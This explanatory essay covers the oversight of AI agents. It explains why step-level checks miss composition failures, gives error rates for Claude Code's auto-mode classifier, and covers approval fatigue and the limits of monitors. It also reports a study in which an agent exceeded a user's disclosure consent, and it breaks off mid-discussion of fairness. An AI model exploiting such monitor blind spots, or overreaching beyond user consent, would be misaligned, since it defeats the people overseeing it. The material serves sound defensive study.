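# When every step an AI agent takes is allowed but the result is not

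## How AI agents are checked, and what a check on single steps can miss

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions it chooses, such as tool calls (requests to other programs), messages and purchases. An agent preparing a quarterly report may query a database, run a calculation, write a document and email it before anyone looks at the result. Companies that use agents therefore place automatic checks, and sometimes people, between the agent and its tools. Most of these checks cover one action at a time, but many of the rules a company has to follow apply to all of the agent's actions taken together, so an agent can pass every check and still break one of those rules.

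In most current agents, a language model picks each action as the task unfolds. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) explain in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the same agent can therefore act differently on two runs of the same task, so nobody can approve its behaviour in advance by reading a fixed list of actions. Later actions also draw on the results of earlier ones, so the significance of an email may depend on a database query made much earlier in the run. They have seen runs range from a handful of actions to thousands.

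A step is one action by an agent, or one stage of a decision process such as a hiring procedure. A trajectory is the ordered record of all the steps in one run, with their inputs and results. In a short example, close to one that Kaptein and colleagues use, an agent has to write a market summary for an outside consultant. It queries the customer database and gets back a few hundred rows showing the price each customer pays. It drafts a report that contains averages and trends from those rows but no customer names, then emails the report to the consultant. Reading the database, writing reports and emailing consultants are all part of this agent's ordinary work. But if the company has a rule that nothing derived from customer prices may leave the building, the email breaks it, and only because of what the agent read two steps earlier.

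### The checks now in place

A gate is a point in a workflow where a program or a person evaluates a rule, and the result decides what happens next. A gate usually uses a step-level check, which compares only the current step with the rule for that step. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the oversight of agents in regulated work as consisting almost entirely of step-level checks.

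The simplest check is a permission list. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, an allow rule lets the agent use a tool without anyone's approval, an ask rule makes the program stop for confirmation, and a deny rule blocks the tool. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code evaluates deny rules first, then ask rules. A developer can also attach hooks, small programs that run when the agent requests a tool and can refuse the request. These controls do limit the agent, since an agent without access to email cannot send any. But a plain permission list covers only the requested tool and perhaps its arguments, not the agent's earlier steps. The agent in the example needs both the database and email, and Kaptein and colleagues point out that those two permissions are enough for it to leak data.

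A content filter checks the text in a step for forbidden material, such as personal details or hate speech. It would stop the email if the report contained a social security number. But the report contains averages of confidential prices, which look like any other averages.

Prompt and output classifiers, such as Llama Guard, are trained models that label text entering or leaving a language model, for example as "safe" or "unsafe". They classify the text based on its meaning as well as on patterns. In the market summary example, the classifier would receive a harmless request and, later, a harmless report.

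Some newer classifiers judge actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in detail. Searches, file reads and edits inside the user's project run without its review. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to a second language model, which decides whether to block them. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the tools' outputs, where an attacker can plant instructions. (A separate probe scans those outputs before the agent reads them.) In the example, the classifier would receive the database query and the email, but not the rows the query returned. Because it also receives the earlier tool calls, it is more than a strict step-level check, although it decides only on the action about to run.

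Anthropic also published error rates for it. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable steps or trajectories that a monitor flags. A fast first stage flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, and it missed 6.6% of a small set of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A slower second stage, which reasons about whatever the first one flags, lowered the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the share of missed actions to 17%.

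An approval request asks a person to decide whether a step goes ahead. Kaptein and colleagues grant that a person who sees the accumulated context can exercise judgement that no automatic rule replicates. People may not do so when a prompt shows them a single command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company paid for a study in which 1,053 testers worked through a coding session where a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

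Anthropic published these numbers to justify a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so people whose own code is at risk may do better. These caveats less easily explain the decline over a session, which fits what Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe as approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that a reviewer has to judge each decision as an expert would while keeping in mind the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions, and that current interfaces give little help. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, against 3% of single requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people do seem to engage more with a plan than with one command out of a hundred. Since August 2026 the classifier has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on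 most paid plans outside large enterprises, so a model now makes approval decisions that many users used to make themselves.

The commands in that study were visibly dangerous, and a more attentive tester could have caught all of them. Sometimes, though, nothing on the screen shows that there is a problem.

### Three purchases of $90

Kurady and colleagues give the simplest example. A company lets an agent buy office supplies, but no single purchase may exceed $100 without approval, and the day's spending may not exceed $250. The agent makes three purchases of $90. The check compares each purchase with the $100 limit and allows it, but together they total $270, which exceeds the daily limit.

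The check gave the right answer for all three purchases, but it didn't take into account how much the agent had already spent that day. Making the check more accurate would therefore not have changed the result. A stricter limit per purchase would not help much, since with a limit of $50 the agent can still go over the daily limit on its sixth purchase.

This is a composition failure, in which every step passes its own check but the steps together break the governing rule. (Kurady and colleagues distinguish four kinds in workflows, including the missing total.) Calling a step "permissible", "allowed" or "compliant" here means only that it passes the rule applied to that step. The step may still be unwise, or one that someone who knew the rest of the story would have stopped. Stewart, in *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification*, likewise uses "compliant" for an action that meets the requirements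 on single actions, and allows that a trajectory made up entirely of compliant actions may be impermissible. The third purchase of $90 is permissible in this sense, even though it takes the company over its daily limit.

Two other kinds of check would have caught the problem. A check with memory runs at each step and also uses a record of earlier steps, such as a running total. With $180 on record, it would refuse the third purchase. A trajectory-level check evaluates the whole trajectory, either so far or once it is finished. A bookkeeper who adds up the receipts in the evening performs such a check, too late to stop the purchase but perhaps in time to return the goods. The amount of information a check needs varies greatly with the rule. The daily limit requires only one number, but the market summary would require a record of which data went into which document, which is much more work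 for the company to keep.

Many rules need no memory. Stewart's example is a spam filter that classifies each email without memory of past classifications and without affecting how the system behaves later. Someone can check whether it treats individual emails correctly by looking at them one at a time.

### What does not count as a composition failure

Suppose the agent buys a chair for $140 and the check misreads the price and allows the purchase. That purchase broke a rule by itself, so a better check would have stopped it. The 17% of overreaching actions that got past Anthropic's classifier are failures of this kind. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to it. More accurate classifiers will reduce such misses, but they won't stop three purchases of $90, each allowed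 on its own. A vendor's detection rate on single bad actions is therefore poor evidence about composition failures.

A bug can also lead to the same $270 bill. Suppose the company keeps a running total, which stands at $90, and the agent sends two more orders of $90 at the same moment. For each order, the program reads the total as $90, adds $90, gets $180 and approves. Programmers call this a race condition, because the check works only if orders arrive one after another. Kurady and colleagues distinguish such faults from composition failures, which can occur even when the steps run strictly in sequence and every component does what its specification requires.

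A purchasing system with no daily total is defective in the everyday sense of the word, but the distinction between a faulty check and a missing one matters to whoever has to find the defect. Testers can expose the race condition in the running total by sending it simultaneous orders. But no test of the $100 check will reveal that a $250 check is missing, because the $100 check works.

A company that never set a daily limit and finds $270 of stationery on its account has a gap in its rules, not a composition failure, because there was no governing rule for the three purchases to break or for a monitor to enforce. Stewart uses a broader definition, which includes trajectories that lead to systematic discrimination or cumulative harm even if nobody had written a rule against them. That definition is sensible for discussing ethics, but the narrower one is more useful for someone setting up oversight,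 because a gate needs a rule to evaluate, and if nobody has written the rule, the first job is to write it.

### Longer tasks and regulated decisions

All of this is much more likely in a task with several hundred steps than in one with three, because small amounts add up, documents are edited many times, and the person who approves step 400 is unlikely to remember step 4. Agents are moving towards longer tasks. Anthropic, for example, recommends its classifier partly because it lets the agent work for hours on a large task without stopping to ask.

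Regulated firms have adopted AI agents quickly but given them limited autonomy. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British finance, published a survey of how firms use AI. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents, and 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents for tasks such as executing trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes. The main concern is the 46%, because their agents are only as safe as their predefined rules, and an agent that follows all of them may still break the rule that the firm has to keep.

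When decisions are about people, some of the rules that govern them concern fairness. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar in ways relevant to the task have similar chances of each outcome. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, and equal opportunity requires equal selection rates among the qualified people in each group. A decision can satisfy one of these last two rules and violate the other. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, with 40 qualified people in the first and 20 in the second. If an employer hires ten qualified people from each group, it satisfies demographic parity, but it has hired a quarter of the qualified people in the first group and half of those in the second. If it instead hires half of the qualified people in each group, it satisfies equal opportunity, but the groups' overall selection rates are 20% and 10%.

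Any of these requirements can apply at different points in a process. In hiring, local fairness means that every stage must be fair, including the screening of applications, the skills test and the interview, while global fairness means that only the final outcome, who gets the job, must be fair.

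## How to tell whether a rule can be checked one step at a time

A company can safely check a rule one step at a time if passing every step guarantees that the agent has kept the rule. The company can test this by looking for two runs that give the check the same information, even though the agent broke the rule in only one of them. If such a pair exists, the check has to treat both runs alike, so it will either allow the breach or stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. If no such pair exists, the information is enough to judge a run, but it may come too late to prevent a breach.

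### Two days of purchases

Consider the purchasing agent again, with its limits of $100 per purchase and $250 per day. On Monday it makes three purchases of $80, which come to $240. On Tuesday it makes three purchases of $90, which come to $270. The step-level check returns the same verdicts on both days: pass, pass, pass. Suppose a supervisor receives only these verdicts and has to work out whether the agent stayed within the daily limit. Whatever method the supervisor uses, be it a spreadsheet or a very capable AI model, the same list of verdicts leads to the same answer. If that answer is "within the limit", it is wrong about Tuesday, and if it is "over the limit", it is wrong about Monday. So no function of the verdicts can separate the two days. (A method that involves chance has the same odds of each answer on both days, which is no better.)

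A check without memory will either allow some days that break the limit or refuse some purchases that don't, even if it uses the price of each purchase. It has to treat a $90 purchase the same way every time. If it refuses the purchase, it blocks an agent that buys only one thing all day, for $90, and so keeps both rules. If it allows the purchase, it will also allow a second and a third, even when they take the day's total over the limit.

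The argument doesn't apply to a check with memory, because its running total differs between the two days. Such a check also decides about one purchase at a time, but it refuses Tuesday's third purchase and allows all of Monday's. Whether step-level oversight can catch the problem therefore depends on what information the check has. A vendor who promises to check every action hasn't said what information the check keeps about earlier ones.

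Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, measured how much it helps for a guard to keep track of an agent's earlier actions. They gave an agent running on the language model Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but the user had consented to only a limited amount in total. Without a guard, the agent went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task, it still did so in 20 of 60. A guard that added up the disclosures and refused any that would exceed the limit prevented all failures in 60 runs, and it blocked nothing in 120 control runs where nothing needed blocking. Although the task was small and artificial, and a second model, Gemma-4, never went over the limit even without a guard, the Qwen3-30B results are what we would expect from the argument.

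A record of the agent's steps is not enough to check a rule that depends on a fact outside those steps. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes actions that the user wants and that look appropriate to the model, but break company policy because of facts held elsewhere in the organisation. Suppose an agent emails a plan to a contractor whose contract ended yesterday. A complete log of the run would look the same as one from last week, when the email was allowed, so the check also needs access to the staff directory.

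### Stewart's three conditions

Mathematicians call a set closed under an operation if applying the operation to members of the set always gives another member. Even numbers are closed under addition, but numbers below 100 are not. Stewart uses this idea to define ethical non-closure. C(a) means that action a meets the requirements on single actions, and V(T) means that trajectory T is impermissible. A system exhibits ethical non-closure if there is at least one trajectory T for which V(T) is true and C(a) is true of every action a in T. The purchasing agent exhibits it because its actions on Tuesday form such a trajectory.

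Stewart adds that in such cases no function of the verdicts determines V. This is true of the daily limit, as the Monday and Tuesday example shows, but it is slightly too broad as a general claim. Suppose the agent may make at most two purchases a day. Three purchases that each pass the price check break this rule, so it is a case of non-closure, but anyone can detect the breach by counting the verdicts. The pair test gets both cases right, because any two days with the same number of verdicts either both keep the two-purchase rule or both break it.

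Stewart names three conditions that together suggest that compliance at every step guarantees compliance overall. Stewart calls them heuristics rather than formal theorems, and says they are not independent of each other.

Observability means that an auditor can tell whether an action complies from what is visible at the time, without anything the system has stored from earlier interactions. A recommendation may look fine to an auditor who cannot see the user profile behind it. Decomposability means that the verdicts on individual actions determine the verdict on the trajectory, whatever the actions and their order. In Stewart's example of a failure, a recommender system may radicalise someone by suggesting A and then B, but not B and then A. Monotonicity means that adding a compliant action to a compliant trajectory always leaves it compliant. This fails in the purchasing example, where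 the trajectory was compliant at $180 and the third $90 purchase passed its check, but the purchase made the trajectory non-compliant.

Monotonicity is the most important of the three conditions. If a run with no actions is compliant, and no compliant action can turn a compliant run into a violation, then by induction every run of compliant actions is compliant. This proof does not need the other two conditions. Decomposability is not enough by itself, because the two-purchase rule satisfies it and three permitted purchases still break that rule. An auditor using Stewart's list should therefore start by looking for an acceptable step that could turn an acceptable run into a violation.

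Adding memory can restore monotonicity. If a purchase is compliant only when it is at most $100 and brings the day's total to at most $250, no compliant purchase can break the daily limit. For a larger set of rules, this is hard to see by inspection, but a computer can check a proof of it. *Tether* (2026) presents a policy with 24 rules and a memory of earlier steps, and a proof that every finite sequence of actions the policy allows preserves seven safety conditions. A language model writes such proofs by induction on the sequence of actions, and the proof checker Lean verifies them. The guarantee applies to a formal model of the agent's actions and doesn't cover any safety condition the company forgot to include.

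### Four classes of rule

Long before there were AI agents, computer scientists studied which rules a monitor can enforce. Their results sort rules into four classes, which the table applies to the purchasing agent.

| What the rule concerns | Example | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| One step | No purchase above $100 | A step-level check |
| The steps so far | No more than $250 a day | A check with memory |
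| Something that must eventually happen | The agent files a receipt for every order | An audit after the run ends or a deadline passes |
| A comparison between runs | Small suppliers win orders as often as large ones | Records or tests covering many runs |

A rule can be checked one step at a time only if each step contains every fact the rule depends on. A price limit meets this condition if the order includes the price. Some rules don't need a check at every step. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a company can check once, before the task starts, whether an agent has a registered owner and purpose.

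Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) covers rules about the steps so far. It describes monitors that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. For example, a rule might forbid the program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", switches to "file read" when the program first reads a file, and blocks every message from then on.

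A monitor of this kind has no information about the future or about other runs. Schneider concludes that it can enforce a rule only if the rule judges each run by itself. Any breach must also show up after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Such rules are called safety properties, where "safety" means only that some definite bad thing never happens. The daily limit is a safety property because the bad thing is a finite list of purchases adding up to more than $250. Basin et al. (2012) also classify access rules that depend on a user's history as safety properties.

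Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a similar result for gates that stand between an AI agent and its tools. A gate can enforce a rule without blocking or changing any run that follows it if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise every acceptable beginning of a run. For a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, the gate needs one counter per recipient per day and a clock that the agent cannot tamper with. The theorem assumes that the gate gets correct answers to any factual questions the rule raises. A computer can reliably add up transfers, but deciding whether an email contains personal data takes judgement, and if that judgement is wrong, the gate's decision can be wrong too.

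A rule in this class can still be hard to enforce. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that a monitor has to cover all of them. This is a serious problem with agents that can write and run their own code. The monitor also has to be able to stop the thing it monitors. For example, a rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a shared resource is a safety property, because a breach shows after ten seconds and cannot be undone. But a monitor cannot prevent the breach, because it cannot stop time.

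Rules that something must eventually happen, which computer scientists call liveness properties, are different because no unfinished run can break them. If the agent has not filed the receipt by step 50, it may still file it at step 51. Ray's example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A gate cannot take back a payment it has allowed if the confirmation never comes, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that would have confirmed it. A program that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce the rule, but this works only for actions that can wait.

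A company can deal with such a rule in other ways. It can set a deadline, such as requiring the receipt within 24 hours, so that a breach can be detected at a definite moment, though not always prevented. It can also stop the agent from doing anything else until it has filed the receipt. Schneider describes a rule of this type, under which a seller who has taken a customer's money may do nothing except deliver the service. The seller can still keep the money and do nothing at all. An auditor can also look for the receipt once the run is over, so a rule with the word "eventually" is much less of a problem for a check on finished runs than for a gate in the middle of a run.

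### Rules that compare runs

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) study rules that apply to a whole set of runs, which they call hyperproperties. They contrast two rules about a computer service. Someone can check the rule "the mean response time in each run is less than one second" by looking at each run separately. Checking the rule "the mean response time over all runs is less than one second" requires looking at the runs together, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others were.

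Selection rates work the same way. Suppose an agent handles one job application per run and rejects an applicant. The same run could come from a system that selects men and women at equal rates or from one that rarely selects women, so by the pair test no monitor of that run can distinguish the two. If the agent instead handles 500 applications in one run, a trajectory-level check can compute the rates within that run from its log. If it handles them in 500 runs, a company can get the same information by keeping a shared record across runs. Kaptein and colleagues include a shared record in their framework for rules that depend on facts no single agent's log contains.

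Even with a shared record, a breach of a rule about an average over all runs is never final. Clarkson and Schneider observe that enough quick responses can always bring a mean response time back down. A company that wants a definite answer has to choose a window, such as the last 500 applications, and its rule language must then support arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that past-time linear temporal logic, a common logic for monitoring, cannot directly express error rates over a rolling window because it cannot add numbers.

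Some rules cannot be checked even with a complete record of everything the agent did, because they concern what it would have done in other circumstances. Pandey and colleagues describe an assistant that schedules meetings. It may reveal when its user is free, but its choice of times must not depend on why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the user has a confidential job interview at the same time, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, and either offer is fine by itself. But if the assistant's choice depends on the interview, someone who knows how it chooses times can learn about the interview from the offer.

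Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that judges each run on its own and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any of these violations. The rule requires two runs that match in everything the assistant may take into account to also match in what it discloses. A single run always matches itself, so every run taken alone follows the rule, and a monitor that flags one raises a false alarm, however intelligent the monitor is.

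Nine language models also acted as judges in this test, with 30 trials each. When they reviewed the actions of one run step by step, eight never blocked anything, and the ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in three trials, about as often as it did in harmless runs. All nine blocked an openly forbidden action every time, so general leniency does not explain these results. When the same models saw both runs side by side, eight of them caught the violation in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17. Comparing runs therefore makes detection possible, but a weak judge can still miss the violation.

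A company with a rule like this can accept false alarms, for example by blocking every message the assistant writes after it has read the private reasons. It can also run its own tests, changing only the hidden reason and comparing the results, or compare runs while the agent is in use. Language models choose partly at random, so one difference between two runs proves little, and a tester needs many pairs. Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way and found no leak in 80 trials, which still allows a true leak rate of up to 3.7%. It may be simpler to prevent leaks by never giving the reasons to the part of the system that chooses the slot, so its choice can't depend on them.

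### Step limits that guarantee the total

When a company has to use a check that has no memory, it can enforce a stricter rule that implies the one it cares about. Schneider notes that a monitor can always do this, but that the stricter rule may forbid a good deal that was acceptable; at the extreme, it forbids everything.

For the daily limit, the stricter rule is easy to find. If the agent makes at most n purchases a day, limiting each one to $250/n keeps the day's total within $250. No higher limit guarantees this if it applies equally to every purchase. With three purchases the limit is $83.33, which allows Monday's purchases and stops Tuesday's. But it also stops a $90 purchase on a day when the agent buys nothing else. With ten purchases a day the limit falls to $25, and the agent can no longer buy a $60 keyboard, even though the company allows $250 a day.

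The guarantee also depends on there being no more than n purchases. A fixed workflow with three purchasing stages limits purchases to three by design. An agent that chooses its own actions could make a fourth, so something has to count them, and counting requires memory. A check that can store a count can usually store the total spent, which is more useful. Dividing the budget therefore makes most sense when the steps happen in places that cannot share a record, such as three branch offices that each receive a third of the money.

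A limit on risk can be divided among steps in the same way, because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. If a company wants at most 5% of its 50-step runs to contain a violation that got past the gate, the gate can meet that limit by missing at most 0.1% of violations at each step. Ray proves a version of this for gates that use an AI judge, assuming the violations used to set the judge's threshold resemble those that occur later. Ray also shows that setting the threshold on whole runs avoids dividing by the number of steps, if there are enough runs to learn from.

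Ray's experiments suggest that checks held to a low miss rate also block many acceptable actions. In a test of 23 AI judges on single decisions, every judge blocked everything when the permitted miss rate was 5%. The small sample explains much of this, since half of 35 violations is too few to certify a rate that low. At 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B still blocked 78% of the acceptable requests. In a separate test with a working agent, a strict gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls and lowered its task success rate from 25% to 18%.

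Differential privacy uses a measure of privacy loss that was designed to add up across steps. For software that adds random noise to its answers about a database, it guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. If the first answer has a loss of ε₁ and the second a loss of ε₂, whatever the first answer was, the probability of getting that pair of answers changes by at most a factor of e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂). Because the losses add, an administrator who sets a total privacy budget of 1 can allow ten questions at 0.1 each, or keep a running total and refuse the first question that would exceed the budget.

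Simple addition overstates the loss when there are many questions. A hundred questions at 0.1 each add up to 10, but a more refined theorem gives a total of about 6.3 in exchange for a slightly weaker guarantee, with an extra error term of one in a million. The administrator can then allow more questions within the same budget.

Differential privacy compares what the software would do with and without a person's record, so nobody could verify it by watching the answers. The guarantee comes from a proof about how the software generates the noise. Differential privacy is therefore an exception to the pattern in the previous section, because a limit on each step does control a rule that compares runs. The proof requires a step that someone can analyse mathematically, such as a noisy average but not an email written by a language model.

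### Was each step really permissible?

So far the step rules have come from a company, and whether a step follows them has been a matter of fact. With moral rules, one can object that a step that contributes to a terrible result was never permissible. Stewart illustrates harm that has no single cause using the Harmless Torturers, a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that turns a switch once on each of a thousand instruments, one for every victim. Together they cause the victims severe pain, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

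Parfit did not think the individual steps were permissible, although this looks like a composition failure in which a thousand harmless steps add up to an atrocity. He considered it a mistake to think that an act's effects cannot make it wrong if they are imperceptible (Shrader-Frechette 1987). The act may be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause perceptible harm. If that is right, every torturer acts wrongly, and a check uses a bad standard if it passes each press because nobody feels it.

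Parfit's view seems right about the torturers, but it doesn't rescue the step-level check. To apply Parfit's standard, the check would have to know about the other 999 presses. If only one torturer pressed the button and the others stayed at home, nobody would notice anything. The press itself is the same in both situations, so they form a pair that a check on single presses cannot separate. One can say that the step was permissible and the whole was not, or that the step was wrong because of the others, and in either case whoever judges the step needs information about the others. (A log of one torturer's actions would not provide it, since each of them presses only once.)

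Shrader-Frechette argues that probabilistic risk assessment handles allegedly imperceptible effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's framework does. Such a method can assign each button press a small expected harm instead of treating it as harmless. That is useful for oversight, whatever one thinks of the philosophy, because an overseer can add up small harms to find a large total, but not if each press is recorded as harmless.

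### A badly chosen proxy

Stewart's main real-world example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. In Stewart's account, each prediction passed its checks because the predicted costs were accurate and the algorithm did not explicitly use race, yet Black patients as a group lost out. Stewart concedes that the algorithm's objective was badly chosen, and uses the case to illustrate how to detect harm across a trajectory, not as an example of pure non-closure. The original study suggests that the case is not a composition failure at all.

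Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, trace the bias to the algorithm's use of predicted health costs as a proxy for patients' need for care. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. The researchers estimate that this more than halved the number of Black patients identified for extra care.

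Looking at a single patient shows whether composition played any part. A Black patient whose care has cost little because of poor access to doctors gets a score that understates how ill that patient is. The score is wrong by the standard that matters, which is need, and it would be just as wrong if the algorithm had never scored anyone else. The company checked every step against the wrong rule, which was that the algorithm should predict costs accurately. In the purchasing case, by contrast, a $90 purchase is wrong only if two others came before it.

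The repair also suggests that the error was in the algorithm's target. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined costs with health. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, without giving the algorithm a memory of earlier patients or adding a check on the whole process. Later researchers also treat the case as an error in the target. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026), for instance, classifies it as a proxy failure.

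Stewart is right about detection, though. A reviewer with one patient's file would probably not have noticed the bias, since the cost prediction was reasonable and some patients do cost less than others who are equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the health of Black and White patients with the same score. Among patients who scored high enough to be enrolled automatically, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. An auditor may therefore need thousands of patients' records to find a fault that is present in every score.

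## Proofs that fair components can form an unfair system

The health-cost algorithm gave individual patients the wrong scores, so a better target could repair most of the bias. A system can also treat people unfairly when each of its parts is fair. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves this for several common ways of combining decisions.

Most of their theorems use individual fairness, under which similar people must have similar chances. They assume that each task has its own distance between any two people, from 0 (identical for this task) to 1 (as different as possible). Two people can therefore be identical as job candidates but far apart as supermarket customers. A classifier is any procedure that says yes or no to a person, possibly with some randomness. It is fair if two people's chances of a yes never differ by more than the distance between them. If two applicants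 are 0.2 apart, an employer may interview one with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.5, but not 0.4.

Somebody has to supply these distances, which Dwork and Ilvento call the main practical barrier to using the definition. Their theorems assume the correct distances are available. This makes the negative results more worrying, because the unfairness cannot come from a mistake about who is similar to whom.

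### Two advertisers and one slot

Suppose a web page has room for one ad. A grocery delivery service bids to show its ad to Ana with probability 0.8 and to Ben with probability 0.2, which is fair because Ana is much more likely to order groceries. A recruiter considers Ana and Ben equally qualified for a job and bids on each with probability 0.5. When both advertisers bid on the same person, the grocery service outbids the recruiter.

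Ana sees the job ad only if the grocery service doesn't bid and the recruiter does, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. For Ben the probability is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. So Ben is four times as likely as Ana to see the job ad, even though their distance for the job is 0 and both advertisers are fair.

The recruiter can't solve this by choosing a different fair bid. To be fair, it must bid on both people with the same probability b, so Ana sees the ad with probability 0.2b and Ben with 0.8b. These are equal only if b is 0, in which case nobody sees the ad. This is the simplest case of the proof. The grocery service's preferences can also widen the gap when the two people differ slightly as job candidates. Suppose their distance for the job is 0.1, and the recruiter bids on Ben with probability 0.5 and on Ana with 0.4. Then Ben sees the ad with probability 0.4 and Ana with 0.08, a gap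 of 0.32, when the task permits at most 0.1.

If a coin toss decides whenever both advertisers bid, Ana sees the job ad with probability 0.3 and Ben with 0.45, which is better but still unfair. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no tie-breaking rule guarantees fairness in general. For any two tasks whose distances are not all 0 or 1, and any tie-breaking rule, there are classifiers that are fair by themselves but become unfair for at least one task when they compete.

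The theorem establishes that such classifiers exist, but not how often they occur. If the grocery service bid equally on Ana and Ben, the recruiter's ad would reach them equally too. To gauge the size of the problem, the researchers simulated groups of 100 students who could each receive one invitation, either to a seminar or to a free pizza lunch at the same time. When the seminar always won ties, 23% of pairs of students had a larger gap in their chances of pizza than the distances allowed, and the worst excess in a group averaged 0.35. When a coin toss broke ties, the excesses were smaller but affected both events. These rates may not resemble those of a real system, because the students were invented and the classifiers favoured the best-qualified students as far as fairness allowed. But Dwork and Ilvento also cite observational work by Lambrecht and Tucker, who found that job ads meant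 to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers competed harder for some groups.

An employer could also exploit the effect on purpose, using two advertisements that would not look discriminatory by themselves. If more women than men mention teamwork on their résumés, an employer who wants to hire men for a technical job could aggressively advertise a teamwork job to the same people, so that many women never see the advertisement for the technical job.

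### At least one acceptance

Students usually apply to several colleges and need only one to accept them. So even if every college is fair, the chance of at least one acceptance matters most to a student.

Suppose two students are 0.2 apart, and each of two colleges accepts the weaker student with probability 0.1 and the stronger with probability 0.3, which is the largest gap allowed. If the colleges decide independently, the weaker student gets at least one acceptance with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and the stronger with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.32. In general, if each college accepts the stronger student with probability p and the weaker with probability r, the gap after two applications is (p − r)(2 − p − r), so it grows whenever p and r add up to less than 1.

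As the students send more applications, the gap widens and then narrows, because both eventually become almost certain to get in somewhere. In this example, the gap peaks at 0.42 after five applications and falls back below 0.2 only after sixteen, more than most students send.

Whether this result is unfair depends on the measure. The weaker student's chance almost doubled, and the ratio between the two chances fell from 3 to about 2.7, so someone who measures fairness by ratios could say that things improved. Individual fairness is measured by differences, and the difference grew. Dwork and Ilvento accept that ratios may sometimes be the better measure when comparing groups. Because the two measures disagree here, an auditor has to choose one before looking at the results.

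The gap between two students' chances stays within the permitted limit if acceptance is likely enough for everyone. Suppose a set of colleges is fair as a whole and gives every student at least an even chance of at least one acceptance. If another fair college joins and also accepts every student with probability at least one half, the larger set is fair too. A student fails only if the old set and the new college both reject them, and each of these probabilities is at most one half. Replacing one student with another changes each probability by at most D, the distance between the two students. In the product, each change is multiplied by at most one half, so the product changes by at most ½D + ½D = D. For example, if two students have chances of 0.5 and 0.7 at each college, applying to two colleges raises their chances of at least one acceptance to 0.75 and 0.91, and the gap shrinks from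 0.2 to 0.16.

A high chance of passing each stage protects fairness when a person needs only one yes, but not when they must pass every stage. Dwork and Ilvento show that if two people pass each stage with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the gap between their chances of passing every stage is larger than the original 0.4 for any process of two to eight stages. With two stages, their chances are 0.81 and 0.25, a gap of 0.56.

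Fair colleges also can't make up for differences in how many colleges students apply to. If two equally good students each have a 0.3 chance at any college, and one can afford five application fees while the other can afford one, their chances of getting in somewhere are 0.83 and 0.3. Something similar happens when admission and financial aid are separate decisions. A university may admit ten equally good students and then enter them all in a lottery for full aid with equal chances. If two of them have families who can pay, those two will attend either way, while three who need full support can attend only if they win. The admissions office and the aid office can each defend its decision, but equally good students still have different chances of attending.

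### When groups drift apart and people do not

The same arithmetic affects rules about groups. Parity among equally qualified people requires each group to have the same average chance at a given level of qualification. Equal opportunity is one form of this rule. Suppose a college accepts each applicant in one group with probability 0.75. In the other group, it accepts half the applicants with certainty and the other half with probability 0.5. Both groups average 0.75, so parity holds.

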